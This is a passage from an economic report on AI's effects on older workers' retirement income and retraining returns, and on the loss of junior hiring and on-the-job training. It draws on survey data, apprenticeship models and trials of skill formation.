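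Senior staff are also more involved with AI than the averages suggest. Sanzenbacher cites a survey in which 42% of senior decision-makers aged 55 and over used generative AI. In an AARP survey of employers, 46% said employees aged 40 and over made most or all of the decisions about how to use it.

In AARP's May 2026 survey, 24% of workers aged 50 and over considered AI a threat to their line of work and 19% considered it an opportunity. Only 12% had taken AI training, although 49% said they were interested, according to Generations. The size of that gap suggests that many were not offered training, although it is easy to express interest in a survey. In related AARP research, 8% of workers said an employer had denied them training because of their age, and 12% said their age had cost them a promotion.

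BenefitsPRO (2026) reports that the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, recommends encouraging workers over 50 to use AI to learn new skills while drawing on their experience. The institute also wants employers to give them paid time to practise. It argues that older workers have the judgement needed to check what AI produces. AARP commissioned the study, which draws on interviews with business leaders, AI experts and training providers, so it is better evidence of what the interviewees believe than of how well older workers perform with AI.

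Older workers who lose their jobs face the harder problem of getting hired again. Generation, an employment non-profit, surveyed 1,488 employers in the United States and four European countries. In the US, 90% of hiring managers said they were likely to consider candidates under 35 for roles that use AI, but only 32% said so of people aged 60 and over, according to Automotive Dive. Managers' survey answers may differ from whom they hire, but if even part of this preference carries over into hiring, a 60-year-old who loses a job to AI will have the most trouble getting hired for the roles that AI creates.

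### Whether AI could keep people working longer

Pizzinelli and Tavares, economists at the International Monetary Fund, are more hopeful about older workers who keep their jobs. They divide exposed occupations by how much society is likely to insist on human supervision, based on factors such as responsibility for errors, contact with the public and required training. Legal assistants, lawyers and judges have similar exposure, but people will accept software doing an assistant's routine work sooner than they will accept it acting as a lawyer or judge without supervision. At each level of education, older workers are more likely than younger ones to have jobs where AI would assist them.

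These jobs also tend to pay better, require less physical effort and allow more work from home, all of which older workers value, but they are more stressful. The classification predicts where people will keep control, assuming today's preferences last. It doesn't measure whether AI has helped anyone so far.

Some evidence from Europe suggests that AI can go along with longer careers. Casas and Román (2024), in *The impact of artificial intelligence in the early retirement decision*, followed 17,573 people in 24 countries from 2004 to 2016. Those in occupations where AI had advanced most, or where experts expected it to matter most, were less likely to retire early, but only if they had a university education. The AI of that period mostly found patterns in data and made predictions. There may also be a simpler explanation. In Sanzenbacher's figures, exposed American jobs already had fewer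 exits before ChatGPT, so people may have stayed in them because they were good jobs, with AI playing little part.

Even if AI raises incomes, people won't necessarily work longer. Older households own more shares than younger ones, and Pizzinelli and Tavares note that a rise in share prices would let some older workers retire sooner. Others might work longer to invest more while their pay is high.

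Workers now in mid-career may reach retirement in a worse position than today's older workers. Pizzinelli and Tavares studied American men born between 1935 and 1944, who were in mid-career when manufacturing jobs began to disappear. Between 1980 and 2000, manufacturing's share of this group's employment fell by more than 7 percentage points, while the share in lower-paying industries rose by about 9 points. Men born 20 years later mostly moved into better-paying industries. If AI affects workers in the same way, people now in their forties could reach 60 having earned and saved less for two decades.

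### What early exit does to a pension

Leaving work early lowers retirement income in several ways. For Americans born in 1960 or later, claiming Social Security at 62 instead of the full retirement age of 67 permanently reduces the benefit by 30%. Early retirees also stop adding to their private savings, which have to last longer.

Suppose a woman expects $2,000 a month from Social Security at 67. She has saved $300,000 by 62 and plans to add $10,000 a year, spending the total evenly until she is 90. Leaving aside investment returns and inflation, losing her job for good at 62 has this effect:

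| | Retires at 67 | Retires at 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security, per year | $24,000 | $16,800 |
| Savings at retirement | $350,000 | $300,000 |
| Income from savings, per year | $15,200 | $10,700 |
| Total, per year | $39,200 | $27,500 |

Her yearly income is 30% lower for the rest of her life, on top of five years' lost pay.

Meanwhile, governments are counting on people to work longer. Sanzenbacher writes in *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* that the Social Security trust fund will run out in 2032, and that benefits will then fall by 22% unless the law changes. That would reduce the total for the woman who stopped at 62 to about $23,800. If Congress instead raised the full retirement age to 68 and kept the current formula for early claims, a person claiming at 62 would receive 65% of the full benefit, down from 70%.

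More generous support for older people who lose their jobs would soften these losses, but could also make it easier to stop looking for work. Pizzinelli and Tavares want benefits that protect people from a large loss of pension just before retirement and still reward them for taking a new job, even at lower pay. In *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers*, they also recommend hiring incentives and help finding suitable vacancies, which would address employers' reluctance more directly.

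One proposal would raise the retirement age only for the top 40% of earners, on the grounds that they can more easily work longer. Sanzenbacher points out that these workers' jobs are the most exposed to AI. In his sample, older workers with above-average exposure earned $1,410 a week, compared with $869 for the rest. They still leave work less often than lower-paid workers, but the difference has been shrinking since 2022.

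## What retraining returns at different ages

A bookkeeper who loses her job at 60 could train for other work instead of retiring, and so could one who loses hers at 35. Economists treat this as an investment decision. The worker gives up money now, in fees and lost pay, in return for higher earnings until retirement:

value of retraining = Σ g / (1 + r)^t − C, summed from t = 1 to N

Here g is the yearly gain in pay, N is the number of working years left, r is the worker's discount rate for future income, and C is the cost of retraining. The table uses a retirement age of 65, a discount rate of 5% and a cost of $30,000.

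| Age at retraining | Years left | Value if pay rises by $12,000 a year | Value if pay rises by $4,000 a year | Smallest yearly gain that covers the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 43 | $181,000 | $40,000 | $1,710 |
| 35 | 30 | $154,000 | $31,000 | $1,950 |
| 50 | 15 | $95,000 | $12,000 | $2,890 |
| 60 | 5 | $22,000 | −$13,000 | $6,930 |

Retraining that raises earnings by $12,000 a year pays off at all four ages. If it raises them by $4,000 a year, recovering the cost takes about ten years, so it pays off at 35 but loses money at 60.

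The table uses the same training cost and the same pay rise for every age. In practice, older people may learn more slowly or find that employers won't hire them for their new skills, and they usually give up a higher wage while they study. But a worker who would have been unemployed anyway gives up little pay. If a public programme covers the fees and the remaining cost is $10,000, training that raises pay by even $4,000 a year is worthwhile at 60.

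### Returns for people from exposed jobs

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) estimates gains of about these two sizes for Americans who retrained after working in AI-exposed occupations. It uses records of training that the US government funded between 2012 and 2024 under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the country's main retraining programme. An intermediate version of the paper counts 1.9 million spells of training. The paper compares trainees with similar people who sought help from the same public system but received only job-search assistance.

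Before 2020, trainees from AI-exposed occupations later earned about $1,000 a quarter more than matched comparison workers. By 2022–24, the difference was $3,000 a quarter. Trainees from less exposed occupations had high returns throughout. Hyman and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed work, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI.

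The August 2025 version of the paper, whose data end in 2023, gave a different explanation. It estimated the average return at $1,466 a quarter for trainees from exposed jobs and $1,945 for the rest, and found that most of the gains in both groups came in the most recent years. Employers were then so short of staff that they considered people they would normally have passed over, and a training certificate may have helped them choose. If that was the reason, returns could fall now that firms are hiring little. But a tight labour market should have raised returns for both groups, so the later finding that less exposed workers had high returns throughout is evidence against it as the whole explanation.

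Under the newer explanation, older workers are still at a disadvantage because most of the gains came from changing occupation, which older people are less likely to do, as Pizzinelli and Tavares also find.

People who train may also differ from people who don't. The August 2025 version matched each trainee with a non-trainee who had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupation and exposure quintile, and was as similar as possible in age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. The two groups had nearly equal earnings before the programme, which is reassuring. But a caseworker decides who may train, and could favour applicants who seem determined or have a job lined up. Among people from exposed jobs, 30% of trainees were employed when they enrolled, compared with 20% of their matches.

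The estimates also leave out most of the cost of retraining, because they compare earnings only in the three quarters after people leave the programme. Trainees from exposed jobs stayed in it about two quarters longer than their matches. At their previous pay of about $10,900 a quarter, they could have lost up to $21,000 in earnings over that extra time, although some worked while they trained. Three quarters of earnings also cannot show whether a gain will last for 30 years.

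The August 2025 estimates include only 108,215 of more than 1.6 million training spells, mainly because local offices often don't record occupations. The trainees had earned about $40,000 a year on average, in 2010 dollars, and their most common AI-exposed jobs were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. The results are therefore of little use for predicting what a displaced lawyer or finance manager would gain from retraining. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *AI took your job* that the results do not mean everyone should take a training course.

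### What the retrainability index measures

Hyman and colleagues also rank occupations by whether people who leave them can train for better-paid work that is more exposed to AI. For each destination, the index in the August 2025 version multiplies how much further trainees moved towards exposed work than their matches did by how much more their pay grew. The pay difference is first rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a score is negative when trainees move towards less exposed work, however much their pay rises.

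Three of 23 broad occupational groups score above zero: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts and media. Health support ranks 20th, even though many nursing assistants raised their pay by becoming registered nurses. Office support ranks 22nd, partly because customer service representatives often became truck drivers or movers. A group can therefore score low even when its workers move successfully away from AI. Legal work ranks first, but paralegals often moved into jobs such as insurance claims clerk, which the researchers presume machines could do.

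They conclude that 25–40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that trainees on average did at least as well as their matches on both pay and exposure. But if training had no effect and the two outcomes were unrelated, about a quarter of occupations would meet both criteria by chance (½ × ½). For people who started in exposed jobs, 21–23% of occupations met both.

### Evidence by age

Hyman and colleagues split their results by exposure instead of age, and their trainees from exposed jobs were 40 on average. The best direct comparison of age groups is much older. *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2003) followed about 65,000 people in Washington State who lost long-held jobs in the early 1990s and stayed in the state's workforce. About 15% completed community college courses around the time they lost their jobs.

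Displaced workers aged 35 or over were less likely than younger ones to enrol in community college, but those who did gained about as much. A year of college raised the older group's long-term earnings by about 7% for men and 10% for women, according to *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (2005).

Despite this equality, a typical older worker may not gain as much as a typical younger one. In the first table, a 60-year-old needs to expect at least $6,930 a year to make training worthwhile, while a 35-year-old needs only $1,950. If people choose sensibly, only older workers with unusually good prospects will enrol, so their average gain should be larger than that of younger trainees. Jacobson and colleagues instead found similar gains, which suggests that the benefits of training are distributed differently among older workers as a whole than among younger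 ones.

Their estimates of what the students themselves got back assume that students lost half as much pay while studying as the earnings records suggest:

| Private return to a year of college | Under 35 | 35 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Received per dollar spent, in present value | $3.07–$5.40 | $1.69–$3.05 |
| Yearly rate of return, men | 13.1% | 11.4% |
| Yearly rate of return, women | 21.2% | 15.7% |

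The older students still did well because they were only 43 on average and had about 20 years of work ahead. The results are a poor guide for people of 60, particularly because students earned less in the first year after college than they otherwise would have, and their gains then grew over time. Someone with five years of work left would miss most of those gains.

Society pays most of the fees, and its return depends on how much work the students gave up. Older men earned about $12,350 less during a year of study than they otherwise would have. The yearly return to society was only 1.4% if they could really have earned that money, but as high as 11% if they had no job to go to. Training therefore makes most sense for older people when jobs are scarce, provided employers will hire them afterwards.

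The subject mattered more than the student's age. A year of science, mathematics, health or technical courses raised older men's earnings by about 10% and older women's by 21%, while other courses added only 3–5%. These other courses made up about half the credits men completed and nearly two thirds of those women completed. Some of these estimates may be biased, because the number of credits people later completed also predicted their earnings before they enrolled.

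Recent data show worse outcomes at older ages. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed 23 million completed spells in WIOA programmes, mostly from 2017 to 2023. Their index gives equal weight to the change in pay and to whether the new job involves fewer routine tasks, and they count any score above zero as a success.

| Age | Share with a successful outcome |
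|---|---|
| 20–24 | 65% |
| 25–29 | 61% |
| 35–39 | 59% |
| 45–49 | 55% |
| 55–59 | 50% |
| 60–64 | 47% |

These figures do not measure returns to training, because fewer than 5% of the participants received any. The rest mainly got help with finding work. Young people's pay also tends to rise quickly without a government programme, and the table has no comparison group to measure this. On the other hand, the index leaves out people who did not find work, so Jacobs and Canedy think it may understate the disadvantage of older participants. Only about 1% of the records contain enough information on occupations to calculate a score.

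Success rates in this study fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023, while Hyman and colleagues found returns rising over the same period. Both findings can be true because this study compares trainees' pay before and after the programme, whereas Hyman and colleagues compare trainees with similar job seekers. If trainees' real pay stays the same while the comparison group's pay falls by $3,000 a quarter, the return to training is $3,000 a quarter, even though trainees earn no more than before.

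Earlier evaluations are another reason to be cautious about the large recent returns. Jacobs and Canedy describe randomised trials in which US government training did not significantly improve employment or earnings. They report better results for programmes tied to employers, including some that train people for jobs in a particular industry. In their own data, 71% of apprentices and of people on courses customised for an employer had a successful outcome, compared with 58% of participants who received no training. But employers choose their apprentices, and may choose people who would have done well anyway.

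Evidence on retraining people who lose jobs to foreign trade is mixed too. Jacobs and Canedy note that the benefits of retraining can take years to appear, which again favours younger workers.

### Paying people to take a lower-paid job

Card and colleagues reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found weaker returns for older participants. Governments can also help older workers through wage insurance, which makes up part of their lost wages when they take a new job. This avoids the problem of weaker returns because workers can receive support without retraining.

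Under the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, people who lost jobs because of foreign trade could receive unemployment benefits for longer if they trained. Those aged 50 or over could instead take a lower-paid job, and the government would pay up to half the difference in wages for up to two years. A worker who had earned $40,000 and accepted $32,000 could receive $4,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses data on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms to compare people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people just under 50. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could lower employment among the older group. To account for this, the study subtracts the change at age 50 among workers whose firms were refused entry to the trade programme.

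Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8–17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 (26%) more, not counting the subsidy, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same researchers. Most of the gain came from workers returning to work sooner. The scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

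Workers on both sides of the cutoff could get training, so the study comes close to comparing the two policies. For people of about 50, adding wage insurance produced better results over four years than offering training alone. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that the two may have similar long-term effects.

Retraining can match the wage-insurance gain only if its returns are high. Using the $30,000 cost from the first table and ignoring discounting, the net gains over four years are

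with $12,000 a year: 4 × $12,000 − $30,000 = $18,000

with $4,000 a year: 4 × $4,000 − $30,000 = −$14,000

A 35-year-old could then collect the $12,000 for another 26 years, while a 60-year-old would have one year left. This favours wage insurance late in a career. But the two estimates come from different groups of workers, and the wage-insurance result applies to people aged about 50.

Wage insurance also has to be easy to use. A Canadian trial that covered 75% of lost wages had modest effects, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. A German scheme for workers aged 50 or over covered 50% of lost wages in the first year and 30% in the second. Few workers took part, perhaps because they had to apply before starting the new job. Estimates of the scheme's effect are too imprecise to be very useful.

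A large scheme could work less well than the American one, because employers who know the government will top up wages may offer less. Workers hired through it might also take jobs from other people. In the American scheme, eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry, so an office worker displaced by AI could use the subsidy to return quickly to similar work and lose that job too.

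### When the new job becomes exposed too

Younger workers lose their advantage in retraining if AI soon takes over the new occupation too. In the first table, a 35-year-old gains more than a 60-year-old only because the higher pay lasts longer. If AI takes over the occupation after five years, both get five years of gains, and $4,000 a year would not cover the $30,000 cost at either age. A gain of $12,000 a year would still be worthwhile, since it would recover the cost in about three years. Rapid progress in AI therefore most weakens the case for long courses with modest returns, which used to make sense for young workers.

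Training for work less exposed to AI has paid better so far. In the August 2025 version of their study, Hyman and colleagues found that people who trained for exposed occupations gained $1,039 a quarter relative to their matches. The paper's 29% penalty compares this with the $1,466 average gain for all trainees from exposed jobs. The gain was 54% smaller than the $2,272 gained by people who trained for less exposed occupations. The two groups chose different careers and may have had different abilities, so someone who switched courses would not necessarily have gained the difference.

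Jacobs and Canedy find that the most common destination for trainees was heavy-truck driving, which 16% entered. About 5% became registered nurses and another 5% practical nurses. These jobs are less exposed to language models than office work, but they can be physically hard for a 60-year-old. Among all WIOA participants, whether or not they trained, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation.

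A measure of exposure can also go out of date. Jacobs and Canedy measured routine tasks because their data mostly predate generative AI. They point out that someone who moves into less routine work would count as safer from automation while becoming more exposed to AI. A cashier who trains as a paralegal might be one example.

About 200,000 Americans a year receive WIOA training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, or about $2,500 each. If a tenth of the 6.1 million highly exposed workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider least able to adapt lost their jobs in one year, they would need about three times as many vouchers as are issued now. So many extra trainees could also push down pay in the occupations they entered, an effect that estimates from today's small programme don't measure.

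### Public measures in 2026

In May 2026, Casselman reported in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* that the US Congress had not updated job-retraining programmes for AI. Labour experts also doubted that unemployment insurance, which lasts up to 26 weeks in most states, would cover many of the workers at greatest risk.

The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, introduced in Congress in February, would fund pilot training projects for people at risk of losing work to AI, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would go further, giving workers individual training accounts and paying employers to keep or redeploy staff. According to a summary by PolicyRisk (2026), temporary tax changes for AI data centres would fund it for five years, and participants would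 pay part of their training costs.

Under the bill, workers would not have to prove that AI was the main reason they lost work, a question that economists have not settled even with millions of payroll records. The bill's priority groups include displaced workers, people whose pay has fallen, and recent graduates and entry-level workers facing weak hiring. Programmes for laid-off workers can miss these last two groups. None of the groups is defined by age, so a 23-year-old and a 60-year-old could both qualify for a training account, although the older worker might gain more from wage insurance.

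Warner's bill would also set aside $3 million to study gaps in labour-market data, including on entry-level hiring and displacement. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of such proposals, calls them first steps. It recommends stronger unemployment insurance and policies that governments can expand if AI's effects on work grow.

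## What happens to training on the job when juniors are not hired

A trainee accountant who spends a winter reconciling ledgers learns what normal accounts look like and can later tell when something is wrong. People learn most of this tacit knowledge in junior jobs, and a retraining course is a poor substitute. Whatever the reason, employers have been hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI, so fewer people are getting that practice.

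### How beginners pay for their training

Entry-level workers have long done routine tasks in return for mentoring and a path to expertise, as Soundararajan writes in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*. They accept less pay than their work is worth, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares the difference to tuition fees. Some also work long hours in exchange for training, such as junior investment bankers, who routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week, according to Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). Meanwhile, the employer can sell the juniors' work. A law firm can bill clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, the economist Luis Garicano writes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*.

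In the invented figures below, software can do the same routine work for $10,000 a year, so the firm would no longer pay a person more than that for it.

| Per year of training | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the junior's routine work | $85,000 | $10,000 |
| Junior's wage | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Senior staff's time spent teaching | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Firm's gain or loss | +$10,000 | −$65,000 |

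The firm now loses $195,000 over a junior's three years of training. Cutting the wage cannot eliminate the loss, because even an unpaid junior would cost the firm $15,000 a year.

The training may still be worth having. If it turns someone who could earn $50,000 elsewhere into someone who produces $150,000, it pays for itself in about two years of senior work. But the firm can't recover the $195,000 it spent. It could try by paying the newly trained employee $85,000 a year for three years, but a rival that trained nobody could offer $140,000 and still make a profit. Gary Becker argued in 1964 that firms will not pay for general skills, meaning skills that are equally useful to other employers, because other employers can poach the people who have them. Beginners therefore have to pay for such training themselves, which they did by accepting low wages. Few 22-year-olds can afford to work for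 nothing and pay $15,000 a year as well, and banks are reluctant to lend for training because they cannot repossess a skill.

Becker's argument is strongest where people change jobs easily. Much of what a junior learns is specific to one employer, and American office workers now switch jobs less often, so a firm that trains people has a better chance of keeping them. But a firm may still leave training to other firms and hire the people they train. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that cutting junior posts saves money immediately but reduces the supply of experienced people later. If most firms in an industry cut these posts, there will be few trained people to hire.

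### When an apprenticeship stays profitable

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when a firm would still want to take on apprentices. They assume that the apprentice has no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, as Luis Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Their condition is

V / a > e ≈ 2.718

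where V is the yearly output of a fully trained person working with AI, and a is the yearly output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. When the ratio is above e, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below e, training gets shorter and may stop altogether.

The number e comes from the pace of teaching. In a simplified version of the model, the apprentice works unpaid for T years but can leave at any time t, and would then earn y(t) a year from what he has learned so far. He stays only as long as finishing is worth at least as much to him as leaving:

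y(t) ≤ V × e^(−r(T − t))

Here r is the rate at which he discounts future income. A senior who taught everything in the first week would lose the apprentice in the second, so the senior spreads the teaching out and lets y(t) rise just fast enough to keep him. The present value of the apprentice's work to the firm is then

T × V × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T is 1/r, and at that length the apprentice starts by producing V/e, or about 37% of V. If AI can only replace people who produce less than that, nothing changes, because apprentices already start above its level. If AI can also replace people who produce more than that, the senior has to teach more at the start and has less knowledge left to exchange for work. The table assumes that V is $200,000 and r is 20%.

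| Output needed to beat AI (a) | V / a | Length of training | Value of the apprentice's work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 4.0 | 5.0 years | $368,000 |
| $100,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | $347,000 |
| $150,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 years | $216,000 |
| $180,000 | 1.1 | 6 months | $95,000 |

The firm stops taking apprentices when the amount in the last column no longer covers the cost of recruiting and teaching them. In this version, the firm has lost only 6% of the value at a ratio of 2. The losses become steep as AI gets close to what a trained person can do, with no sudden drop at e.

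AI can also raise V by making trained people more productive. If V doubles from $200,000 to $400,000 while a doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, the ratio is still 4 and apprenticeships are safe. Rayo calls this a race between the floor (a) and the ceiling (V). A company could find out which is ahead by comparing what a highly trained employee produces using AI with what AI produces alone, but no one has yet measured this for whole occupations. The floor has certainly been rising, since AI agents can now complete tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

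The assumptions are fairly realistic for a small law partnership but less so elsewhere. Many students borrow to train, for instance for law school. Seniors also do not fully control what juniors learn, since a junior can ask a chatbot to explain what a senior would have held back. The simplified version also assumes that work above the AI's level keeps its full price, but that price may fall if clients come to expect cheaper advice in general.

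### What the next generation inherits

Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE, asks what an entire economy loses when AI takes over entry-level work. In his model, experts need beginners for routine tasks, and beginners who work beside an expert acquire that expert's tacit knowledge. Automating those tasks raises output straight away, but the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been. The September 2025 version estimates the cost as

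yearly growth lost, in percentage points = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − s × x^(1/θ))^(θ/L)]

Here g is the previous growth rate of output per person, s is the share of entry-level tasks automated, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge. θ measures how widely experts differ in skill, and people spend L years as novices and then L years as experts. Ide sets g at 2%, x at 65%, θ at 0.5 and L at 20, and takes the immediate gains from other economists' forecasts.

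| | 5% of entry-level tasks automated | 30% automated |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain in productivity | 0.71% | 7% |
| Growth lost each year | 0.05 points | 0.35 points |
| Time until the gain is used up | Within 15 years | Within 20 years |
| Output in 2100, compared with no AI | −2.7% | −14.2% |

Ide says this estimate is not a calibration or a forecast, and it depends heavily on how much growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. If that share were 30% instead of 65%, automating 30% of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth by about 0.07 percentage points. The calculation also treats all use of AI as automation and leaves out ideas that AI helps people discover. If AI sped up research enough to add 0.35 percentage points to growth, it would cancel even the larger loss. The 2026 version of the paper omits the estimate from its main text.

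That version shows that training can suffer even if every beginner finds a job. The most skilled experts automate and take on fewer novices, who then go to less skilled experts, learn less, and later become weaker mentors themselves. The effect on output t periods after the automation is

output with automation / output without = (m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/n)^(−(1 − θ)) × (1 − Δ/n)^(θt)

Before automation, each expert's project needs n novices. Δ is the amount of the novices' work that machines take over, and machines are m/h times as productive as novices at that work. The first two terms are the immediate gains, from better machines and from more experts being able to find staff. The last term shrinks every period as skills fall behind. With Ide's illustrative values (n = 1.7, Δ = 0.5, m/h = 2, θ = 0.5), output is 68% higher at first and 19% higher after two periods. The gain is gone after three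 periods, and output is 16% lower after four. If a period lasts ten years, most of the people who decide to automate will have retired before the losses begin.

Evidence from other settings suggests that it matters whom beginners learn from. Ide cites Oyer's finding that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards. Using Spanish records, Arellano-Bover found that people who started at large employers earned more over the long run, partly because they seem to have learned more there. At a Fortune 500 firm, young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

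The model's most questionable assumption is that each expert can run only one project. If AI halves the number of juniors a project needs but frees a partner to run three projects instead of one, a partner who employed four juniors now employs six. Ide accepts that growth could then speed up. He thinks the hiring data so far look more like displacement, though he notes that they don't show where the missing juniors went. Some routine work also teaches juniors nothing, so automating it doesn't harm training.

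### Whether people learn while AI does the work

Beginners who do get hired may learn less if AI does the difficult parts for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each engineer completed two coding tasks with Trio and then took a quiz without AI. Half the engineers had an AI assistant during the tasks.

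The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and did worst on questions about finding errors. They were not significantly faster, taking about 19.5 minutes compared with 23. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference in scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. A quiz straight after the task is also weak evidence of what people would know after a year in the job.

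Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, and the more able or curious engineers may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials by Bastani, Liu, Barcaui, Kumar and their colleagues, and by Contractor and Reyes.

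| Trial | Participants | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school pupils | Answered maths questions freely | Exam scores 17% lower without AI |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same trial | Gave hints only | No detectable loss |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 people | Helped with tasks | 0.42 standard deviations lower without AI |
| Barcaui | 120 people | Chatbot with no restrictions | 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
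| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | Assistant with free access | 0.27 standard deviations higher without AI |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 people | Coached people practising empathic conversation | 0.98 standard deviations higher on most measures |

The trial with school pupils offers the clearest evidence on design because it assigned pupils to versions at random. Pupils whose version gave answers freely did 48% better during practice but worse in the exam. Those whose version gave hints did 127% better during practice and no worse in the exam. An employer who saw only the practice results would have thought both versions taught well. In the trials by Liu and colleagues and by Contractor and Reyes, people who asked for explanations or hints also did better afterwards than people who asked for finished work.

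A low price may push people towards the harmful kind of use. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could give up points from their score to get AI help. Those who could get help for fewer points asked for it more often. Their scoring rate later improved by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for people who had to give up more points and 1.95 for people with no AI. The difference between 1.32 and 1.95 is not significant at the usual 5% level.

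Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population. The experiments are small and short, and most participants were students, who had no manager to correct them or client to answer to. The companies that hold millions of conversation logs do not test what their users can do without AI.

### Surgeons and software engineers

Surgery went through a similar change before generative AI. Matthew Beane spent two years observing operations at five American hospitals and published his findings in 2019. In open surgery the surgeon needs the trainee's help, so trainees practise constantly. A surgeon using a robot can do almost everything alone, so trainees mostly watched. Only a minority became competent with the robot, by specialising early, rehearsing with videos and simulators, and operating with less supervision than the rules required.

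These hospitals all still took trainees, but training broke down because the surgeon no longer needed their help, as the apprenticeship models also predict. However, the surgeon still controls the robot's every movement, so the robot takes over much less of the work than an AI agent that writes a whole program.

South Korea is further along in both AI use and the decline of junior hiring. About 52% of workers there use generative AI for work, almost double the American rate, and large technology companies have mostly stopped recruiting graduates in yearly cohorts. Job postings in information technology fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of the postings were for beginners. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six software engineers with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates who hoped to enter the profession.

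Yu and Moon found that senior engineers now use AI to handle the small bug fixes and routine features that used to go to juniors. The students in the study were also missing out on struggling with hard problems, which is how earlier programmers had learned. Using AI for coursework had become so normal at their universities that they could hardly choose to opt out. The engineers and students also saw the situation differently, which made it hard for either group to fix it.

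The interviews suggest how training might break down, but they can't show how often it does. The researchers recruited the participants through their own contacts, none of the juniors had yet worked as an engineer, and nobody tested their skills.

### Whether AI could train people faster

Beginners used to wait for a busy senior colleague to answer their questions. In 12 of 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, juniors no longer asked seniors about syntax or which library to choose, because AI answered those questions. They still went to seniors about business rules and system design, which are closer to the tacit knowledge they need. One called AI "a tutor that's there for you". Most also said they learned less deeply this way.

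A well-designed AI tutor can teach very effectively. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students using a tutor that made them work through each step themselves learned more, in less time, than their peers did in an actively taught class. The students were tested immediately after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later. In a workplace study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, when the AI assistant went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they started using it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions.

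If juniors learned faster, the exchange in the first table could still work. If a junior with AI could soon do $60,000 worth of work that AI cannot do alone, and needed only half as much of the seniors' time, the firm's yearly loss would shrink from $65,000 to $2,500. Some employers seem to be moving junior jobs in this direction. Westby and colleagues, cited by Rost and Stephany, found that after ChatGPT's release there were fewer junior software vacancies relative to senior ones, and that the remaining junior advertisements asked for more problem-solving and communication. They also asked for more experience, which beginners lack. German managers, too, were less willing to use AI in place of a beginner when the work was complex.

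A few large employers have announced plans that go against the trend. IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, with junior developers spending less time on routine code and more with customers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, planned to hire 1,111 interns in 2026. Plans can change, internships are not permanent jobs, and both companies are large enough to keep many of the people they train. Still, the plans suggest that some firms expect beginners to be worth the cost.

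A shortage of experienced staff could also correct itself by pushing up senior pay. That would give beginners more reason to accept poor terms at the start, and in Garicano and Rayo's model a higher V makes apprentices more profitable. However, the trained worker gets most of a pay rise, and rivals have more reason to poach. If the trained employee in the first example became worth $200,000 a year, a rival could offer $190,000, and the firm that did the training would still have lost $195,000. Higher senior pay therefore helps most where firms can keep their trainees or trainees can cover the cost of their own training.

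### Who could pay for junior posts

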